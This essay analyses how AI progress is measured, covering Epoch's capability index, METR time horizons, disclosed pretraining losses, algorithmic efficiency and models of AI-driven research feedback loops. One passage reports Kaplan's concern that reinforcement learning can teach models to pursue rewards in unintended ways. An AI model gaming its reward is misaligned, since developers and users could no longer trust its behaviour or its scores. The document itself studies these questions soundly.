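A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, and the best models often reach the top within a year or two. Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids this problem by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method. They gave each model an ability, *θ*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and assumed that

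score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*θ* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The constant *s* sets how steeply scores rise with ability on that benchmark. A computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

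The calculation uses neither release dates nor compute, so it doesn't build in any trend. Ho and colleagues still found that the ability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 had 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so a year's progress was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

According to Fogelson and colleagues, scores on this scale rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The published index, which uses larger units, has recently risen 14 points a year. If fivefold yearly growth in compute were the only cause, each tenfold increase in compute would add 20 points. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, which on the same assumption would mean only about 9 points per tenfold increase. The estimated return to compute therefore depends heavily on what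 else developers improved at the same time.

Equal gains on the index may not be equally useful, because the spacing depends on the assumed S-curve. A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses pictures. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

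### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The model itself may take much less time.

To measure it, METR's researchers timed skilled people on software tasks. They then gave the models the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve's steepness can vary between models, so the method does not rely on errors being independent.

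| Date | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 4 hours 50 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 3.5 months, for recent models |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours | about 3.6 months |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the November figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about five doublings, or one every four months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only six hours by then. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set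 of tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The longest horizons depend heavily on estimates. In its revised dataset, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the difference between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks in the same proportion shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert.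 ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Equal multiples of task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in horizons may reflect models moving through this easier range, but the best models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so it cannot explain the fast growth since then.

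A more serious objection is that software tasks with checkable answers differ from most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% reliability, the horizons predicted from capability scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October, which casts doubt on the extrapolated growth rate, whereas a constant gap would only have made the unit misleading.

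METR's newer tests gave similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models could therefore have a 27-hour horizon on programming tasks and a much shorter one on work that depends on judgement.

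### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Epoch AI's index has risen in straight lines and METR's horizons have risen exponentially, which might look like a disagreement about the shape of progress. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for models that had both, and found that

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × *θ* − 4.58)

fitted well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies it by 7.6 a year, which means a doubling every four months. The index is roughly the logarithm of the horizon, just as Elo ratings are a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning.

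In the step-error model, a single process can produce all of these shapes. The error per step halves with each row of the table.

| Error per step | Steps completed half the time | Log₂ of that number | Score on a test of 30-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 3.1 | 8% |
| 4% | 17 | 4.1 | 29% |
| 2% | 34 | 5.1 | 55% |
| 1% | 69 | 6.1 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 7.1 | 86% |

If the rows are equally far apart in time, task length grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the test score follows an S-curve. If the error follows a power law in compute, each row also needs a fixed multiple of the compute in the row above. Task length then grows as a power of compute, and its logarithm grows linearly with the logarithm of compute.

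The right measure depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who work with AI. The first checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each interval. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the best model and a cheaper one will eventually be almost equally good for this engineer. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task, and the best model keeps its advantage for this use.

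They proved the general version of this. If one developer's compute grows exponentially at a faster rate than another's, the gap between their models shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually lasts unless the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute. The index and the time horizon both grow faster than that, so a lead in compute should keep producing a gap on both.

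None of this is evidence of exponential returns. If training compute growing fivefold a year were the only cause of longer horizons, a seven-month doubling would imply a power law with an exponent of

log(2^(12/7)) / log 5 ≈ 0.74,

which is sublinear. The 3.6-month doubling would imply 1.44, which is better than linear, though still a power law. But this second figure is not a believable return to training compute. It is eight times the exponent for the excess loss, and developers were also improving their methods and letting models reason for longer before answering.

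### Faster progress or the middle of an S-curve

On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and acceleration makes the line bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for such a bend in four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch's researchers tried eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

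The first three measures had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This pattern is a single change of pace rather than continuous acceleration, but several curves that keep accelerating fit almost as well, so the test could not determine the future growth rate.

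WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

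Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, but did not claim that progress would certainly level off.

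An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its steepest point. The longest horizons in June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours. Ge and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, a month after the AXRP interview reported a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Their data stopped at an earlier model, released in November 2025.

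Their fitting method helps explain the result, because they minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR had used its logarithm. On the plain scale, a 10% error is twelve minutes for a two-hour horizon but only one second for a ten-second horizon, so the last few models largely determined the shape of the curve. Any short series of recent points can look like the middle of an S-curve.

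Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their model, a system's horizon depends on the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Overall growth can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the previous one slows down. They dated the fastest growth to November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning, and their forecast fell below METR's from about July 2026.

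The results since then do not fit that forecast. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is more than four times what METR's original seven-month trend would have given, and errors in the human times could explain only a factor of 2.3. Progress was therefore faster than the exponential curve that Ge and colleagues considered doubtful. They may still be right that exponential growth depends on a succession of new methods, in which case a long enough gap between methods would end it.

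The pace may have increased a second time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study as finding that Anthropic's capability scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful.

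### Loss and ability at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could not compare loss with ability in the leading models, because developers kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan had led the work on OpenAI's scaling laws in 2020.

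The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
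| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other. The capability scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings. For o1 and o3, the scores are within about two points of Epoch AI's.

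GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that follows pretraining. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-4o to o3 corresponds to a time horizon about fifteen times as long. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3. Anthropic's figures show the same effect on a smaller scale, with a gain of 10.5 points between two Sonnet models of equal loss.

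Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as a limit. Developers could make their loss look worse and lose almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Such a limit would also give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways.

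Over several years, models with lower loss were also more capable. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Perplexity fell only from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76. These values are low because OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

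A small fall in total loss can mean a proportionally larger fall in the part that training can still reduce. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. If it is 0.6, the loss above the floor fell by almost half, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.161 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while total loss fell by only 16%. If the floor is 0.3, the loss above it fell by less than a quarter. Even a fall of almost half would only about double the task length in the step-error model, so most of the growth in time horizons must have come from something else.

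The gain in ability for a given fall in loss has not been constant either. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, loss fell by 0.029 and ability rose by 29 points. Between Fable 5 and Anthropic's unreleased model, loss fell by 0.025 and ability rose by only 16 points. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

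The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has also begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the analysis found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. Before 2026, capabilities rose quickly while the loss hardly moved, so the later fall in loss replaced or supplemented other sources of progress and did not make capabilities grow seven times as fast.

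Researchers disagree about how much to infer from the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and unused computing power took effect within a few months. If so, the fast decline is a delayed catch-up and should not continue for long. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspected a measurement error. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of code, and it changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that an error explains the bend.

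OpenAI's chart, like Constantin's plots, has dates on its horizontal axis, so it cannot show the returns to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training compute on that axis.

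## Better algorithms, and AI's part in finding them

A chart of loss against training compute would still mix the effect of compute with the effect of better network designs, training methods and text, because the models that use the most compute are also the newest. The forecasts of 2015 to 2018 mixed the same two effects. Shakirov's ImageNet curve included every improvement in design between 2011 and 2015, so extending it assumed that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate.

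### Effective compute

Researchers often measure such improvements in units of computation. If a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the training compute, its efficiency gain is 4, and

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

A developer with 10 times the compute and methods 4 times as efficient has 40 times the effective compute.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated this gain for ImageNet by recording how much compute network designs from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half the computation. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Under Moore's law, the same computation became about 11 times cheaper over those years.

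The exact figure depends on small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those would lower the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Progress was faster in translation, where the compute needed for a given score fell 61-fold in three years.

By 2018 the ImageNet gain was 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had found and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times in six years. Better algorithms contributed a fifth of the doublings. They suspected the true share was larger, because their method counts only improvements made after a system can already do the task. For example, enlarging the Atari network until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute AlphaGo used.

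Their result also gives a better estimate of the returns to compute on ImageNet. The winning error took 1.4 years to halve. In that time, training compute doubled 2.8 times and efficiency doubled about once, so halving the error took roughly 14 times the effective compute. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.26.

### Estimates for language models

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models disagree widely, partly because they compare different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical formula to models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues used their common scale for benchmarks to look for newer models that matched an older model's ability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the models from 2023–2025 that had reached a given level of ability with less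 compute than any earlier model.

Two other estimates were designed to isolate the causes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* held both the data and the model size constant.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain |
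|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | about 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16- to 60-fold |

The highest figures describe how quickly a developer can catch up with an ability that already exists. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer can't reach a new level of ability this way, because someone has to train the larger model first.

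The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Statistical formulas avoid such absurd results but need strong assumptions, such as that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The 95% confidence interval for the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times.

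Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods make training as a whole ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 50. Epoch AI also notes that tenfold seems too high, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient.

Better data could account for part of the difference. Patel and Han found that from 2019 to 2025, newer text collections cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, but independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, while their own estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, which suggests a large overlap. They also think newer methods mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an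 experiment with small models cannot measure.

### Gains that grow with compute

Some methods save a larger share of the compute as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design common in language models before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times to reach a lower one.

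This happens whenever the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose the excess loss is *k*₁ × *C*^(−*a*₁) with the old method and *k*₂ × *C*^(−*a*₂) with the new one. The efficiency gain *f* is the factor by which the old method needs more compute for the same loss, so

*k*₁ × (*f* × *C*)^(−*a*₁) = *k*₂ × *C*^(−*a*₂), which gives *f* = (*k*₁/*k*₂)^(1/*a*₁) × *C*^(*a*₂/*a*₁ − 1).

If the exponents are equal, *f* is constant. If *a*₂ is larger, *f* rises as a power of compute, even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage grows 63% a year. That is about a 2.2-fold increase for each tenfold increase in compute.

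They then estimated the total gain at the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Most of the gain comes from a single invention, and both of the larger changes depend on scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. The small changes also overlapped. One set of improvements gave a combined saving of only 7.9-fold, although multiplying their individual savings predicts 21.7-fold.

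The large numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude short of 2023 levels. Another version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, twice as high. Few researchers have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap.

If efficiency gains depend on the amount of training compute, effective compute is no longer the product of two separate factors, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The measured pace of algorithmic progress then also depends on the baseline used for comparison. For example, the same series of Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

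If compute grew more slowly, algorithmic progress would therefore slow too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates, from an earlier version of the same results, that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have doubled only every 13 months, with almost all of the gain coming from the Transformer. Forecasts in which algorithms keep improving at the old rate after compute levels off are probably too optimistic.

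The distortion is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. Davidson thinks companies compare their methods every few months, when compute has grown only a little, so their estimates should be fairly accurate.

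### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers now also spend a lot of compute after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. At run time, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both methods can raise a model's scores without lowering its pretraining loss, which is how o3 could far outscore GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

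The measured returns to longer thinking are roughly logarithmic. On the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line when the number of tokens is on a logarithmic scale:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens).

For example, if each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 percentage points, going from 50% to 70% takes a hundred times as many tokens per answer.

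Toby Ord thinks this seriously limits progress. A developer pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over billions of answers, but users pay for longer thinking with every question. He thinks reinforcement learning is even more expensive. From the charts OpenAI published for o1, he estimated that the same improvement requires either 100 times as much thinking or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also argues that this training helps mostly by teaching models to reason for longer. On the mathematics problems, a model without this training scored only slightly below the trained model's trend line for answers of the same length.

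Reinforcement learning could also grow quickly at first because it started from a small share of total compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress may slow once reinforcement learning uses all the compute available.

One reply is that inference is quickly getting cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes about three times as efficient each year, not counting cheaper hardware, and attributes most of this to distillation. Chip performance per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Together, these gains make the same answer about 4.5 times cheaper each year, so after 18 months a model can think about ten times as long for the same price. If scores grow with the logarithm of thinking time, they would then rise steadily over time at constant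 cost.

The returns to reinforcement learning also depend on the model being trained. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts to produce one success to learn from, while a model that solves it once in ten attempts needs only about ten. Better pretraining therefore reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs. According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, reinforcement learning works very poorly below a certain scale, though nobody has measured how its efficiency changes with scale. Ord's estimate of the compute required comes from a single model, so it may be too pessimistic for developers who improve pretraining at the same time.

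Early reasoning models also brought a large one-time gain. Epoch AI estimates that, on science and mathematics tests, it was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. A gain of this kind raises performance at every level of compute, but further progress still requires multiplying the compute.

### When AI does the research

People have found most of these improvements so far. If AI took over the work, better AI would mean more research, which could lead to still better AI. The simplest model of this describes the efficiency of AI methods, *A*, by

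growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S* × *A*^(−*β*).

*S* is the amount of research done per year and *k* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *A* then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *S* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *A*^(1−*β*).

Growth slows down if *β* is above one and speeds up if *β* is below one, because each doubling of efficiency then adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

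| Doubling | *β* = ½ | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| All four | 2.6 years | 15 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. This cannot happen in practice. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such growth requires the time for each loop to approach zero. By the tenth doubling, the loop in the table would have to finish in 16 days, while training a leading model takes months. Forethought's analysis also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

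Writers on the subject usually give the returns to research as *r* = 1/*β*. Doubling the total research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, so *r* is the exponent of a power law. When *r* is exactly one, returns are linear and the loop produces steady exponential growth. The loop accelerates only when *r* is greater than one, which requires better than linear returns to research but not exponential ones.

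### Evidence on the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Hernandez and Brown cite the well-known example of computer chips. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, because ideas had become harder to find. Even so, density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so *r* was around 5.

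For AI, the same source allows only a very rough estimate. Image-recognition efficiency rose 25-fold from 2012 to 2018, or 4.6 doublings. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion, or 2.5 doublings, which gives an *r* of about 1.8. But investment in startups is a poor measure of research on image networks, and a different measure could easily put *r* below one.

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of *r* for AI software fall both above and below one. Some assumed that efficiency grows threefold a year, and using tenfold instead would roughly double *r*. But part of the measured progress came from growing compute and would not occur on a fixed number of chips, which would lower *r*. On balance, the post leans against an explosion, and gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

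Davidson replies that the correction should be small if companies measure efficiency over short periods. In his example, the uncorrected gain of 3.3 makes the growth rate, and therefore *r*, about 30% too high. A correction of that size is minor if *r* is 3, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9 and reverse the conclusion. Forethought adds in its notes that larger training runs may make entirely new methods useful, so with more compute, researchers might have more left to find than past rates suggest.

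The simple model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They might not if they have to share the same chips for their experiments. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled the output of AI research as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8,

where *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* here stands for other influences on productivity. They took the exponents from American industry statistics, in which pay makes up about 80% of the value that research firms add. The formula fits a striking long-run pattern. Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. With an exponent of 0.2, five doublings of computing power produce one doubling of output.

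Douglas and Verstyuk's index of benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers. They suggest that AI research has been using a growing share of all computing, but their data do not show this because the data cover computing in the whole American economy. *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, studied two computer-vision tasks directly and found that deep-learning research depends much more on computing than ordinary research does.

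This difference could determine whether the loop accelerates. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers with fixed computing power multiplies output by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the two exponents were swapped, it would multiply output by only 1.15. When *β* = ½, the accelerating case in the table, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23% if the exponent on researchers is 0.8, but lowers it by 19% if the exponent is 0.2, so the loop fades. The 19% drop may be too pessimistic, because more efficient methods also let the same chips run more experiments.

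The obstacle may be smaller for improvements in data. Patel and Han mention that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could find many of the past improvements to training text by testing one collection after another. However, most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and selection cannot keep improving forever.

### What AI companies report

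The companies' evidence from late 2026 conflicts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model released in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), Google's internal capability measure had risen at a steady rate. Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

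Partial automation can speed up research surprisingly little. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would only be twice as fast. Even if AI did 80% instantly, research would be only five times as fast.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects the remark to a faster release schedule. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean that ability rises faster per year, so his remark and the October finding could both be true. The October finding is better evidence because it refers to measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview.

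The evidence from Anthropic supports acceleration more strongly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the recent doubling in the company's pace of progress, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR also wrote that much of the evidence withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations.

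Public data give only partial answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This shows that people can produce more code with AI's help, but writing code is only one part of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from a test called InnovationEval and concludes that AI cannot yet do so.

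The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects full automation soon. In an update earlier in 2026, its forecasters moved up by more than a year their estimates of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, for example, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) went much further. All of its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

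Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The update appeared five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. If it relies on that assessment, the two are not independent evidence. A current speed-up also isn't enough to determine *r*. AI could double the pace of research once, and the feedback loop would still fade if the next improvements were hard enough to find.

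### Chollet's and Naam's objections

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made an early case against such a loop in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries give later scientists better tools and knowledge. The number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially, yet by his account progress has been roughly linear, because discoveries get harder to make and larger fields are harder to coordinate.

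A blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, makes a similar argument with a formula. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then over time *T* it grows only in proportion to about *T* × log *T*, slightly faster than a straight line. The formula is modelled on chess, where exponentially more computing brings steady gains in rating, but the post concedes that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess.

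Both arguments depend on the scale used to measure progress. If research effort grows exponentially, efficiency also grows exponentially for any positive *r*, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. Linear progress from exponential effort is therefore consistent with either an accelerating or a fading loop, if progress is measured by something like an Elo rating or a capability index. Scientific discoveries also don't directly increase the number of scientists, whereas better AI methods can let the same chips run more AI researchers. Chollet's point about harder discoveries is a reason to expect a high *β*, but it doesn't show that *β* is above one.

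In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. He accepts that this already happens and expects very fast progress, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

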